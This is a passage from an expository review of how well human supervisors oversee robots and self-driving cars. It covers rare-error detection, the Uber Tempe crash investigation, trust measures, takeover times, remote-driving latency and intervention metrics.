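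The effect is partly a change of threshold. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets become rarer, hits and false alarms both fall, as they do in the table above when the criterion rises. People also look at fewer objects before answering. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* attributes misses to both cautious thresholds and searches that end too early. The distinction matters because changing instructions or incentives may influence a supervisor who sees the evidence but discounts it, whereas one who stops looking has no evidence to weigh.

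Most of these experiments used still pictures, but a supervisor of robots watches a changing scene. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* raises this objection to applying the older results to driving, but cites driving studies in which people also missed rare hazards more often than common ones. According to its title, the effect also holds for highly dangerous hazards.

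Performance also declines with time on the task, a separate effect called the vigilance decrement. *Underload on the Road*, on partially automated driving, explains that performance on tasks with infrequent targets drops mostly in the first 15 minutes and then levels off over the next 30 to 90. An experiment with ten-minute sessions will therefore overestimate how well people supervise for the rest of a shift. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* lists infrequent critical events, dull tasks and poor displays among the causes of the decrement, and notes that drivers in this state tend to turn to other activities.

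The effect of rarity is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an attempt to do so with seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only one, inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, improved the detection of rare targets. It also increased false alarms, and a lower threshold would produce both changes. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) also calls the effect stubborn, and tests a remedy related to deliberately planting faults.

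A real failure can make people more alert, but not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing software agents that write code, participants caught more silent defects when these came directly after a visible failure. A single correct result in between reduced the advantage. If a robot succeeds 99 times between errors, one error would do little to help its supervisor catch the next.

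Improving a robot can therefore make its supervisor worse at catching its errors. If a robot's dangerous errors fell from 10 to 1 per 1,000 decisions, and the supervisor's hit rate fell from 70% to 40% as a result, uncaught errors would still fall from 3 to 0.6 per 1,000 decisions. The public would be safer, but a company that still assumed the 70% hit rate from its early trials would expect only 0.3 uncaught errors, half the true number.

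### The fatal crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. A supervisor was in the driver's seat to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses video from a camera inside the car to reconstruct where the supervisor was looking.

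The car had been moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes. For 34% of that time, the supervisor was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a video. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes, and seven of these glances lasted at least three seconds. The last one began 6 seconds before the impact and lasted 5 seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian.

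NTSB estimated from the sight lines, street lighting and braking tests that an attentive supervisor would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the pedestrian and begin a response that prevented the crash. In signal detection terms, a lower threshold for intervening would not have helped the actual supervisor, because someone looking at a phone receives no evidence about the road.

The NTSB called the Uber supervisor's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. She had supervised the car on this route 73 times, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. She also broke company rules by choosing to stream a video, so the case does not show how rare failures alone would have affected a conscientious supervisor. But supervisors with nothing to do will find other ways to occupy themselves, and the NTSB faulted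 Uber for not planning for this.

Neither the supervisor's response time nor her performance reward measured whether she watched the road when there was no alert, though both would have made her look good at the job. About 19 minutes before the crash, the driving system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. A few months earlier, she had received a reward for her performance, which the company judged by professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

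Uber could have measured this before the crash, because the camera that supplied the NTSB's figures was already in the car, but managers told investigators that they rarely reviewed the videos. After the crash, Uber installed a system that alerts the supervisor and sends a report to a manager when the supervisor looks away from the road for several seconds. Such a system can detect a supervisor looking away, as happened in Tempe, but not one who faces the road while thinking of something else.

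### What trust questionnaires measure

Complacency is a form of misplaced trust, so researchers often ask supervisors how much they trust a robot. In the best-known questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, people rate 12 statements about an automated system from 1 to 7. Seven of the statements express trust, for example that the system is reliable, and five express distrust, for example that the user is wary of it. Researchers usually reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 2 for wariness counts as 6, and average all 12.

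Later scales are more specific to robots. On Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI, people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will behave in various ways, such as functioning successfully. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, by Malle and Ullman, separates trust in a robot's capacity from trust in its moral qualities, such as sincerity. Capacity matters more for someone who has to decide whether a robot will see a kerb. A single average of the two can hide how far people trust the robot's capacity, because a robot that seems honest and well-meaning may still be unable to stay on the pavement.

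A supervisor needs calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the robot is in the current situation, so high trust is not a good result in itself. Trust can be compared with the robot's failure rate if supervisors state the percentage of successes they expect, but not if they give a rating such as 5.7 out of 7. Suppose a robot crosses roads correctly 99% of the time in dry weather and 80% in rain, and a fifth of its crossings take place in rain. Its overall success rate is about 95%. A supervisor who expects 95% in all weather appears calibrated, but would expect one failure in 20 wet crossings when the average would be four. Calibration therefore has to be measured separately for each kind of situation, and the dangerous kinds may have the fewest observations.

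What people say about trust may also differ from what they do. A supervisor may distrust a robot but leave it alone because there are nine others to look after or because every stop needs a written explanation, while another may trust it but check it constantly because the job requires it. Some studies leave out supervision. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) had 326 people watch online videos of a robot arm trying to put a bottle in a bin, to compare how different kinds of failure affect its perceived reliability. The viewers couldn't intervene, so the results can't show how closely they would watch the robot if they were supervising it.

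### Making robots easier to judge

In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) wanted to reduce false alarms by changing how robots move. They recorded both interventions and stated trust.

Their method starts from a safe set, which contains every position and heading from which a robot can still avoid an obstacle. A robot that has detected the obstacle can safely wait until it reaches the edge of this set and then swerve. But a supervisor who thinks the robot turns more slowly than it does will imagine a smaller safe set, and will intervene before the swerve begins. If the robot instead swerves at the edge of the set the supervisor imagines, any robot that crosses this edge must have failed to detect the obstacle, and the supervisor is right to step in.

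To find the edge, McPherson and colleagues score each position by how much room the robot would have if it steered as well as possible. They assume that a person means to intervene when the score drops to a personal threshold, μ, but does so with a random error of standard deviation σ. They estimate μ and σ from the mean and spread of the scores at which the person intervened. They repeat this for a range of assumed turning abilities and keep the one that best fits the person's interventions.

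Twelve people aged 18 to 29 took part. Each drove a simulated robot for a minute, then watched robots approach an obstacle and chose when to intervene. Finally, they supervised teams of robots that travelled back and forth across a screen with ten obstacles. The robots failed to detect an obstacle 20% of the time, and the participant had to remove it before a robot hit it. Participants lost half as many points for a removal as for a crash, which discouraged guessing. An intervention counted as a false alarm if all the robots nearby had detected the obstacle.

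| Where the robots swerved | False alarms per trial |
|---|---|
| At the edge of the true safe set | 12.54 |
| At the edge of the set estimated from the person's interventions | 7.31 |
| At the edge of a set that treats obstacles as twice their size | 4.68 |

Both changes reduced false alarms significantly compared with the true safe set. The personal set and the one with enlarged obstacles did not differ significantly, and participants did not clearly prefer either. The experiment therefore supports giving obstacles more room, but it does not show that a robot needs to learn each supervisor's limits.

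False alarms fell by 42% with the personal set, but ratings of trust did not improve significantly (p = 0.21). McPherson and colleagues had planned to use a fall in false alarms as a measure of trust, so their two measures gave different results. The group was small, so the questionnaire may have missed a real change in trust. Or people may have trusted the robots no more than before but had better evidence, because an early swerve shows that the robot has detected the obstacle.

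McPherson and colleagues report how often people intervened needlessly, but not the hit rate, which is the share of undetected obstacles that people removed in time and is important for safety. Without the hit rate, readers cannot calculate d' or rule out that some of the fall in false alarms came from a general reluctance to intervene. McPherson and colleagues also excluded participants who overestimated how sharply the robots could turn. This suits a model of cautious supervisors, but it removes the people most likely to intervene too late.

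### Novices and experts

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 novices, 11 people with moderate experience and 5 experienced users. All 27 were staff or doctoral students at the Australian research agency CSIRO or at Monash University. They supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnel systems. The researchers had arranged a failure in each system, such as getting stuck in a narrow passage. Participants could intervene once per tunnel system by giving the robot a new point to drive to. Intervening ended the session, and the researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next.

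The study measured the timing of interventions against the moment when the robot had been stuck for ten seconds. Novices intervened significantly earlier than the other groups, often at the first sign of stalling or an obstacle. More experienced people gave the robot time to free itself. The robot explored significantly more ground after their interventions than it did alone, but the difference was not significant after novices' interventions (p = 0.13).

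Confidence did not match these results. On a scale from 1 to 10, novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 on average, experienced users at 6.8 and the middle group at 4.2. Only 19 people gave ratings, but based on these ratings, a company that chose supervisors by confidence would prefer novices to people who did better.

Jiang and colleagues call the study exploratory, and the differences between groups are less certain than their p-values suggest. The analysis of timing appears to treat 108 sessions as coming from 108 people, although each of the 27 participants contributed four. Every session contained a failure, so the study can't give a false alarm rate for a robot that is working properly. Waiting was better here only because a stuck robot harms nobody. The novices' habit of intervening early would be safer if the robot were drifting towards a road.

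In one of the four failures, the robot made a poor choice instead of getting stuck. At a junction, it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short one it had not. Participants had done better with more obvious failures, but only a few recognised and corrected this one. The robot covered more ground without human help than with it.

### Robots that ask for help

Most participants in Jiang and colleagues' study wanted the robot to ask when it needed help. The supervisor would not have to watch constantly, but the robot would have to detect its own errors. Like the supervisor, the robot can fail in two ways, by not asking when it needs help (a missed request) or by asking when it doesn't (a needless request).

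In *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, Norton, Admoni and colleagues collect ways to measure how well a robot judges its own ability. One is the correlation between the robot's uncertainty and its performance. Another is the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots how well the robot does on the tasks it accepts against the share of tasks it rejects.

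For example, suppose a robot would fail 10 of 100 tasks, and hands the tasks it is least confident about to a person:

| Tasks handed over | Of these, robot would have failed | Needless requests | Failures left among the accepted tasks | Success rate on accepted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90.0% |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 95.6% |
| 30 | 9 | 21 | 1 | 98.6% |

If the robot's confidence did not predict failure, it would hand over tasks regardless of whether it could complete them, and the success rate would stay around 90%. A rising curve shows that its confidence does help predict failure. But handing over each further failure takes more needless requests, and even after 30 requests the robot is still confident about one task that it fails.

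Norton and colleagues also describe a risk-averse reward, which adds up points for correct decisions, incorrect decisions and refusals. With 1 point for a success, −1 for a request and −10 for a failure, the three rows score −10, 36 and 29, so ten requests score highest. If a failure scores −50 instead, the rows score −410, −124 and −11, and 30 requests score highest. A designer who sets the penalty for failure too low will therefore get a robot that asks too seldom but still scores well on the reward the designer chose.

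A request must also arrive early enough to be useful. Norton and colleagues define forecasting time as the interval between predicting a failure and the failure itself. They caution that some of the metrics they list still lack robust validation.

A self-assessment that works in simulation may not work on a physical robot. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) tested failure prediction for a robot that steers a guidewire through blood vessels. In simulation, the predictors caught 99.3% to 100% of failures, with a median warning of about 20 to 27 control steps. In physical models of the vessels, the predicted risk rose before failures, but it also rose during successful runs and often passed the 50% level that triggers a warning. The paper attributes this to differences between the simulated and physical set-ups, and notes that false warnings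 could add to the operator's workload or lead to unnecessary withdrawals of the wire. Judging such a predictor therefore also requires its false alarm rate on the physical robot.

### Errors that the robot does not notice

A supervisor who only answers requests can't catch more errors than the robot reports. Let r be the share of dangerous errors for which the robot asks for help, a the share of these requests that the supervisor handles correctly, and w the share of unreported errors that the supervisor notices without help. Then:

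share of errors caught = r × a + (1 − r) × w

Suppose the robot asks for help with 8 of its 10 errors and the supervisor handles 95% of these requests correctly. If the supervisor never looks at the robot otherwise, w is 0 and the share of errors caught is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. Handling every request correctly would raise the share only to 80%. If the supervisor still handles 95% of requests correctly but also watches the robot and notices half of the unreported errors, the share is 86%.

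Both parts of the formula can fail in practice. In the Austin school bus case, the car sent the right question but the supervisor gave the wrong answer, which is a failure of the term a. In Tempe, the car detected an object 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised it as a pedestrian, and it sounded an alert only about 0.2 seconds before the impact. The supervisor had answered an earlier alert within 3 seconds, but with so little warning this time, she would have had to notice the danger herself.

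Helpful requests may also reduce w. A supervisor who has learned that the robot usually asks for help has less reason to watch it, and its unreported errors become rarer as it gets better at asking. The supervisor may also depend on the robot's cameras, so that whatever hides a pedestrian from the software also hides the pedestrian from the supervisor.

Norton and colleagues suggest measuring the share of interventions that the human starts. In safety-critical work, they take a high share as a sign that the robot is performing poorly. A low share is as ambiguous as a low count of interventions, because there may be few unreported errors or the supervisor may be missing them. Records of the robot's requests can't show which is true, since they don't include unreported errors. Someone has to find those errors independently, for example by reviewing recordings of times when the robot did not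 ask for help. Without that check, a company can truthfully state that its supervisors handle 95% of requests correctly, even if they have missed every error that the robot failed to report.

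## Does the supervisor step in soon enough?

A supervisor can notice an error, choose the right response and still act too late. Much of the evidence on timing comes from cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. Studies of remotely controlled vehicles deal mostly with network delay.

### The parts of a response

Steinfeld and colleagues distinguish four parts of a response, and each adds to the total response time. Suppose a delivery robot is moving at 2 metres per second towards an open trench 20 metres ahead. It asks for help when it detects the trench but keeps moving, so the supervisor has 10 seconds before the robot reaches it.

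| Part | Time | Distance left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The request reaches the supervisor | 0.5 s | 19 m |
| The supervisor notices it | 2 s | 15 m |
| The supervisor understands the situation and plans a response | 5 s | 5 m |
| The supervisor sends the stop command and it takes effect | 1 s | 3 m |

The response takes 8.5 seconds, which leaves 1.5 seconds, or 3 metres, before the robot reaches the trench. If the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2 metres to stop, so it stops 1 metre short.

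The supervisor's response time is 8.5 seconds when measured from the robot's request, but 6 seconds when measured from the moment the supervisor notices the problem. A company that starts the clock when the supervisor notices will appear to have faster supervisors than one that starts it at the request, even if the supervisors are equally fast.

Both clocks leave out time that can decide the outcome. If the robot detects the trench only when it is 16 metres away, the supervisor has 8 seconds and the same response comes half a second too late, but both clocks show the same times as before. If the robot never asks for help and the supervisor never notices, neither clock starts, so the average leaves out the worst case.

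### What takeover time measures

In research on cars, takeover time runs from the car's request until the driver starts to drive manually. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on the subject and found two interpretations of when manual driving starts. Some researchers measure until the driver is physically ready, for instance with both hands on the wheel. Others measure until the first deliberate input, usually when the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10%.

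Liang and colleagues prefer the second definition. They cite studies in which the time to get physically ready hardly changed between situations, probably because it is mostly reflex. The second definition is better for judging oversight because a driver can grab the wheel within a second without knowing what is wrong.

No single typical takeover time applies everywhere. Liang and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, in which studies' mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Four manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers in real cars, which averaged only 1.14 seconds. Those drivers may already have been watching the road. If so, we can infer little from their average about how quickly people take over when they are doing something else.

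The review identifies 23 factors that influence takeover time, and dense traffic is one of the clearer ones. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added only 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. Older drivers were slower than younger ones in one study and about as fast in another.

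The kind of danger may matter more than what the driver was doing beforehand. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had people in a simulator take over the driving because of either a crash on the road ahead or a pedestrian. Before taking over, they had no other task, held a conversation or did a memory task. Their takeover manoeuvres were longer and more variable with the pedestrian, while the conversation and memory task had smaller effects on how they controlled the car. A company that tests its supervisors only with stationary obstacles may therefore overestimate how well they would respond to a moving person.

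People also take over more slowly when they are given more time. In one experiment in the review, drivers took over after 2.10 seconds on average when the car warned them 5 seconds ahead, and after 2.89 seconds when it warned them 7 seconds ahead. The 5-second warning produced the faster takeover but left less time afterwards (2.9 seconds against 4.1), so anyone who ranked the two designs by takeover time would choose the more dangerous one.

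### Slow and missing responses

A mean response time can hide the slow responses that cause accidents. Suppose one supervisor of the delivery robot always needs 8.5 seconds to step in, while another needs 7 seconds in eight cases out of ten and 12 seconds in the other two. The second supervisor has the better mean, 8 seconds, but lets the robot fall into the trench in the two slow cases.

Real takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. In 28 experimental conditions that Liang and colleagues list, the standard deviation was between 26% and 61% of the mean. Suppose the supervisor's mean is 8.5 seconds, the standard deviation is a third of that, and the times follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for quantities with a long upper tail. About one response in four would then take more than 10 seconds. To give the supervisor enough time in 99% of cases, the robot would have to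 request a takeover about 17 seconds, or 34 metres, before the trench.

Supervisors sometimes do not respond at all, and researchers have to decide how to count those cases. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) compared warnings in the driver's line of sight with warnings on a tablet beside the wheel. The 29 participants searched for shapes or typed city names until the simulated car issued a request to take over, 7 seconds before a potential collision. They missed 18 requests, about 8% of the total, and the car braked by itself.

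| | Slower city roads | Faster country roads | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed requests | 11 | 7 | |
| Mean response, misses left out | 2.43 s | 2.92 s | Significant (p = 0.003) |
| Mean response, each miss counted as 7 s | 2.86 s | 3.17 s | Not significant (p = 0.17) |

Leaving out missed requests made people look clearly faster in the city, where they missed more of them. Even recording a miss as 7 seconds is generous, since the person did not respond. It would be better to report the share of requests that people answered in time, alongside the response times.

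The misses were also unevenly spread. Gomaa and colleagues divided the participants into two groups by where they looked. The 15 people who looked at the road for shorter periods had 14 of the 18 misses and the other 14 people had four, so an average over all participants would describe neither group well.

### Why a fast takeover can be a poor one

A driver who brakes hard the moment an alarm sounds has a short takeover time, but the car behind may run into them. Researchers therefore also measure takeover quality, for which Liang and colleagues found 38 different indicators. Common ones are:

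- The minimum time to collision is the shortest time, at any point in the manoeuvre, in which the car would hit the obstacle if nothing changed. A car that is 50 metres from a stationary obstacle at 25 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds.
- The maximum deceleration shows how hard the driver braked.
- The maximum steering angle shows how sharply the driver turned the wheel.
- Ratings by the driver cover satisfaction, perceived risk and whether there was enough time.

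These indicators can conflict. Some researchers treat a long minimum time to collision as a sign of a good takeover, but others point out that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly. Braking abruptly looks safe if the only danger is in front, but less so in dense traffic. Researchers have no accepted way to combine the indicators, so two studies can reach opposite conclusions about the same takeover.

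The speed and quality of a takeover may also depend on different things. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, used 466 simulator takeovers to train models that predict both. Drivers with better situation awareness responded faster, but quality depended more on spare capacity, which is how far a driver's ability exceeds the demands of the task. The researchers measured spare capacity partly by asking drivers after each takeover how capable they had felt, so the ratings may partly reflect how well the takeover went rather than explain it.

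Before the analysis, Liang, Kästle and colleagues removed 16 takeovers in which the driver had either taken control before the request or forgotten to press a button. Excluding the early takeovers makes sense in a study of requests, because they have no takeover time. But a driver who sees the danger and takes control before the request is doing what a supervisor should, and takeover time doesn't measure that.

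### How much time should the robot allow?

The time budget is the time between the request and when the car would reach the danger. Many experiments use 7 seconds, and Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10. The studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed recommend anything from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because some researchers wanted to prevent crashes and others asked what felt comfortable.

A time budget must cover the takeover time plus a buffer in which the driver brakes or steers. In the reviewed studies, the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6 seconds after a takeover of 2.65 seconds, so takeover time, the usual metric, covers less than a third of the budget. A slow robot that only has to stop needs a much smaller buffer than a car changing lanes on a motorway.

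Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tried to find the best buffer. In a simulator, 57 drivers each took over nine times at 100 km/h to get past a collision ahead. They did memory tasks of varying difficulty until the takeover request came, and traffic ranged from none to 20 vehicles per kilometre. The time budget was always 7 seconds, or about 194 metres. Nobody crashed, but heavier traffic led to harder braking, sharper steering and shorter times to collision.

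Takeovers with buffers of 5 to 6 seconds were the best on nearly every measure, so Liang and colleagues concluded that cars should allow a buffer of about that length. But every driver had a time budget of 7 seconds, and the buffer was what was left of it after the takeover, so a driver with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds had taken over in 1 to 2 seconds. The experiment shows that quick drivers did better, but it didn't test whether slow drivers would do as well if the car gave them more time.

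Liang and colleagues also asked drivers how much time they would have liked for taking over. Most wanted more than 7 seconds, and those who had taken longer to respond wanted more. They propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds otherwise. A driver expected to need 2 seconds would get 8.35, and one expected to need 5 seconds would get 10.3. The average error in matching the time drivers wanted was 13% smaller with these budgets than with a fixed 7 seconds, but nobody has yet driven with them in this experiment's set-up.

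Gomaa and colleagues did vary the budget in their second study, where 37 people had 4, 8 or 12 seconds before the car stopped driving itself. No danger was visible, and some participants let the whole budget run out before they took over. The study measured takeover quality by the time left over, which here reflects when people chose to act as much as how soon they could. Gomaa and colleagues recommend shorter budgets for hazardous events in simple surroundings, but they varied the budget only for events without a hazard, so this advice still needs a direct test.

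A very early request can also cause problems, because drivers may take it for a false alarm. The review by Liang and colleagues describes an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as drivers get more time and then get worse. The decline is largely in comfort and efficiency, which they count as part of the outcome, and they expect safety to stay high once people have enough time. For a supervisor whose job is to prevent injuries, a request somewhat too early is therefore a much smaller problem than one too late, unless early requests become so frequent that the supervisor starts to ignore them.

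### From the driver's seat to a remote desk

Drivers in the seat can look up and see the road, the mirrors and the obstacle almost at once, and they already know roughly where they are and how fast they are going. Remote supervisors may have been watching another robot in another street, and must first work out which robot needs help, where it is and what it was trying to do. They see only what the cameras transmit and, as DLR (2025), the German aerospace centre, points out, they don't feel the forces and accelerations that help a driver sense how the vehicle is moving. If they are busy with another robot, their response is delayed further.

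The average response time of 2.72 seconds, measured in drivers in their seats, probably underestimates how long remote supervisors take. The methods used to study drivers apply better to remote supervisors than the numbers do. Studies of remote supervisors can measure the time to the first deliberate input, count missed requests, report the slow responses and check the quality of what the supervisor does next.

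A remote supervisor may have more time to look around before acting, because a car that needs no driver on board is supposed to stop safely before it hands over. The time pressure returns if the car has stopped somewhere dangerous or if the supervisor then has to drive it. *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024) addresses the difficulty of controlling a vehicle from outside it. The study used a miniature vehicle to explore a simpler method, in which the remote driver sets the path and the speed separately.

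### Latency, jitter and bandwidth

Latency affects remote control twice, because the picture takes time to reach the supervisor and the command takes time to reach the robot. If each trip takes 0.3 seconds, the supervisor sees where the robot was 0.3 seconds ago, and the robot responds 0.3 seconds after the supervisor acts. A car at 50 km/h travels 4.2 metres during each delay. A remote driver who steers by an old picture may also correct an error that no longer exists, and then have to steer back.

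People can learn to steer a little early if the delay is constant, but not if jitter keeps changing it. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work in which remote drivers coped better with small, stable delays than with highly variable ones. These delays differed in size as well as stability, so the comparison doesn't show how much harm the variation does by itself.

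Limited bandwidth forces the system to compress the video. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people reacted significantly more slowly when the video was strongly compressed. With milder compression, participants noticed the worse picture, but their performance did not drop significantly.

Mobile networks vary a good deal. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite tests in American cities that found an average latency of 82 milliseconds (ms) on 4G, and another study that found latencies of up to 358 ms. Neumeier (2023), in *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday’s Traffic Scenarios*, measured German networks from moving cars and concluded that remote driving is possible in principle but hard to rely on at all times because the networks vary.

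### The 300-millisecond figure

Writers on remote driving often cite 300 ms as the latency at which performance suffers. The figure comes from a 2019 simulator study by Neumeier and colleagues, in which 28 participants drove a slalom between pylons, a winding road and a parking manoeuvre with 0, 150 or 300 ms of added delay. According to Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, 150 ms made no significant difference, while 300 ms clearly made driving worse, especially in the slalom. Participants often coped with 300 ms in simple or slow manoeuvres. On another route, where the delay varied, driving did not consistently get worse.

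This does not establish a safe limit. The harm had already appeared at 300 ms, and it could have begun anywhere above 150 ms because the study tested nothing between the two. The study was small, so it could also have missed a real effect at 150 ms.

Other experiments give similar figures, with some disagreement about which side of the line 300 ms is on:

- Lim, Hwang and colleagues tested 20 people with delays from 0 to 900 ms and found that performance held up to 300 ms.
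- In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people who steered a mobile robot first became significantly slower and less accurate between 200 and 300 ms. Between 400 and 500 ms they no longer slowed down significantly. The paper takes this as the point at which people stop adjusting their speed to make up for the delay. Its statistics imply only ten participants.
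- An experiment from 2006 with ground robots, also described by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, found that longer delays made tasks take longer but did not significantly affect the quality of driving. It made no difference whether the delay was in the picture or in the commands.

Differences between the tasks explain part of the disagreement, since a delay that is harmless on an empty straight road can be too long in a narrow gap. Speed also matters. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) measured a delay of up to 750 ms between a steering command and the car's response, much of it due to the steering system, and considered the car safe only below 20 km/h. At that speed a car travels 4.2 metres in 750 ms, the same distance as in 300 ms at 50 km/h. Neumeier proposes software that suggests a lower speed when latency rises.

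Another reason is that studies measure different delays. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues had 25 people drive a simulated car remotely past hazards such as pedestrians getting off a bus. They added 100 or 300 ms of delay and reduced the video to 2,000 or 500 kilobits per second, and compared this with a best case of no added delay and 9,000 kilobits per second. They measured a total system delay of 413 ms even in the best case, so the "300 ms" condition had about 700 ms in total. A reader who took 300 ms as a limit on the total delay would reject even their best case.

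Added delay and reduced picture quality both increased the load on participants and made their driving modestly worse. With 300 ms of added delay and the better of the two reduced pictures, average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the best case. The researchers could not establish this for the poorer picture. But a remote driver can maintain the same speed and still notice a pedestrian later, so equal speed is weak evidence of equal safety.

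*Towards Massive Interaction with Generalist Robotics* (2024), a review of remote robot control with virtual and augmented reality, found that 49% of studies did not consider the effects of latency (delay) and only 28% analysed it explicitly. If studies leave out latency, a difference in response times between two laboratories may reflect the equipment rather than the people or the interface.

How much latency matters depends on the supervisor's job. It affects every correction when the supervisor steers a vehicle continuously, but it is a small part of the response time when they only have to stop a robot or answer its question. The latencies that robotaxi companies report are also small compared with the response time. In the trench example, cutting latency from 300 to 100 ms in each direction would save 0.4 of the 8.5 seconds. A display that let the supervisor understand the situation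 in 3 seconds instead of 5 would save 2 seconds.

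## Does supervision reduce harm?

Determining whether supervision makes robots safer requires comparing the harm they do with a supervisor to the harm they would do without one. Most outcome metrics cover only the harm done with a supervisor.

### Collisions, contacts and near misses

Counting collisions is the most direct way to measure physical harm, but a brush against a sleeve counts the same as a blow to the head. Steinfeld and colleagues therefore suggest recording the type of each accidental contact by a robot arm, such as glancing or hard. Instead of having an observer judge severity, a sensor can be used to count only the contacts that exceed a force limit.

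In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained two-armed robots to work at a table with a person, and scored each trial as a pass or fail. A trial succeeds only if the robot never touches the person or anything the person is holding, handles the objects correctly and does everything in the right order. The success rate therefore gives a dropped doughnut the same weight as a collision, although the paper also analyses the kinds of failure separately. One of the human roles in the tests is "Supervisor", but this person only points to the object or container that the robot should use. The scores therefore measure how well the robot's software performs and don't show whether a supervisor can catch its mistakes.

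A robot can also come too close without touching anyone. *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Busellato, Cunico and colleagues, 2025) measures how often and how badly a robot breaches a minimum distance between an imaginary sphere around a person's hand and a cylinder around the end of the robot's arm. In some tests, a second robot moved an artificial hand so that every control method was tested on the same movements. The new method predicts where the hand will go and adjusts the safety margin to how uncertain that prediction is. It produced fewer breaches than existing methods, but nobody was supervising the robot, so the reduction came entirely from the controller.

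Near misses are hard to interpret when a robot has a supervisor. If a delivery robot stops 20 centimetres from a child, it may have braked late by itself, or the supervisor may have stopped it at the last moment. If the child jumped aside, neither the robot nor the supervisor prevented the collision. Telling these cases apart requires a record of who acted and when.

Good supervision can increase the number of near misses. Suppose a robot makes ten errors that would each cause a collision without a supervisor, and the supervisor prevents seven of the collisions, four of them narrowly. The result is three collisions and four near misses, instead of ten collisions and no near misses. Anyone who counted only near misses would conclude that the supervisor had made things worse.

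Investigators can learn more about the supervisor by finding the causes of critical incidents, when the robot or the person ran into trouble. Steinfeld and colleagues describe a study of a search-and-rescue competition that traced incidents to the kind of navigation involved, such as finding the way around the site or getting past an obstacle. They also mention a count of "awareness violations", cases in which someone did not get information they should have had. Such analysis can show whether the display or the supervisor failed, but it depends on the investigators' judgement and covers only incidents that somebody noticed.

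### The same intervention rate can mean different things

In the example from Steinfeld and colleagues, a robot that needs human help 20% of the time is 80% effective. Over 100 deliveries, that would mean a human intervenes in 20. The supervisor prevented 20 accidents if the robot would otherwise have hit someone on each of those deliveries, and none if it would have recovered on its own every time, but the system is 80% effective in either case.

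Interventions per hour or per mile have the same weakness. The total is the number of dangerous errors that the supervisor catches plus the number of needless interventions, and either part can change without the other. The supervisor in the earlier example of a delivery robot intervened 57 times in 1,000 decisions. Here are three ways in which that number could fall to 30:

| | Dangerous errors | Errors caught | Needless interventions | All interventions | Errors missed |
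|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 7 | 50 | 57 | 3 |
| The robot improves | 4 | 3 | 27 | 30 | 1 |
| The supervisor watches less closely | 10 | 4 | 26 | 30 | 6 |
| The supervisor learns which situations are harmless | 10 | 7 | 23 | 30 | 3 |

Interventions fall by 47% in all three cases. But the number of missed errors falls to one if the robot improves, doubles if the supervisor watches less closely, and stays the same if the only change is that the supervisor makes fewer unnecessary interventions.

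The unit used to report interventions matters too. A robot that needs two interventions per hour at 10 km/h needs one every 5 kilometres. If it still needs two per hour at 20 km/h, it needs one every 10 kilometres. The rate per kilometre has halved, but the supervisor is as busy as before and the robot may be more dangerous.

### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, California required companies with permits to test self-driving cars to report each year how often safety drivers took control because of a technical failure or another concern. According to the state Department of Motor Vehicles' press release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the reports for the year to November 2025 covered more than 9 million test miles. The department warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Cars operating under a deployment permit,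 which allows commercial service, were exempt from the reporting requirement.

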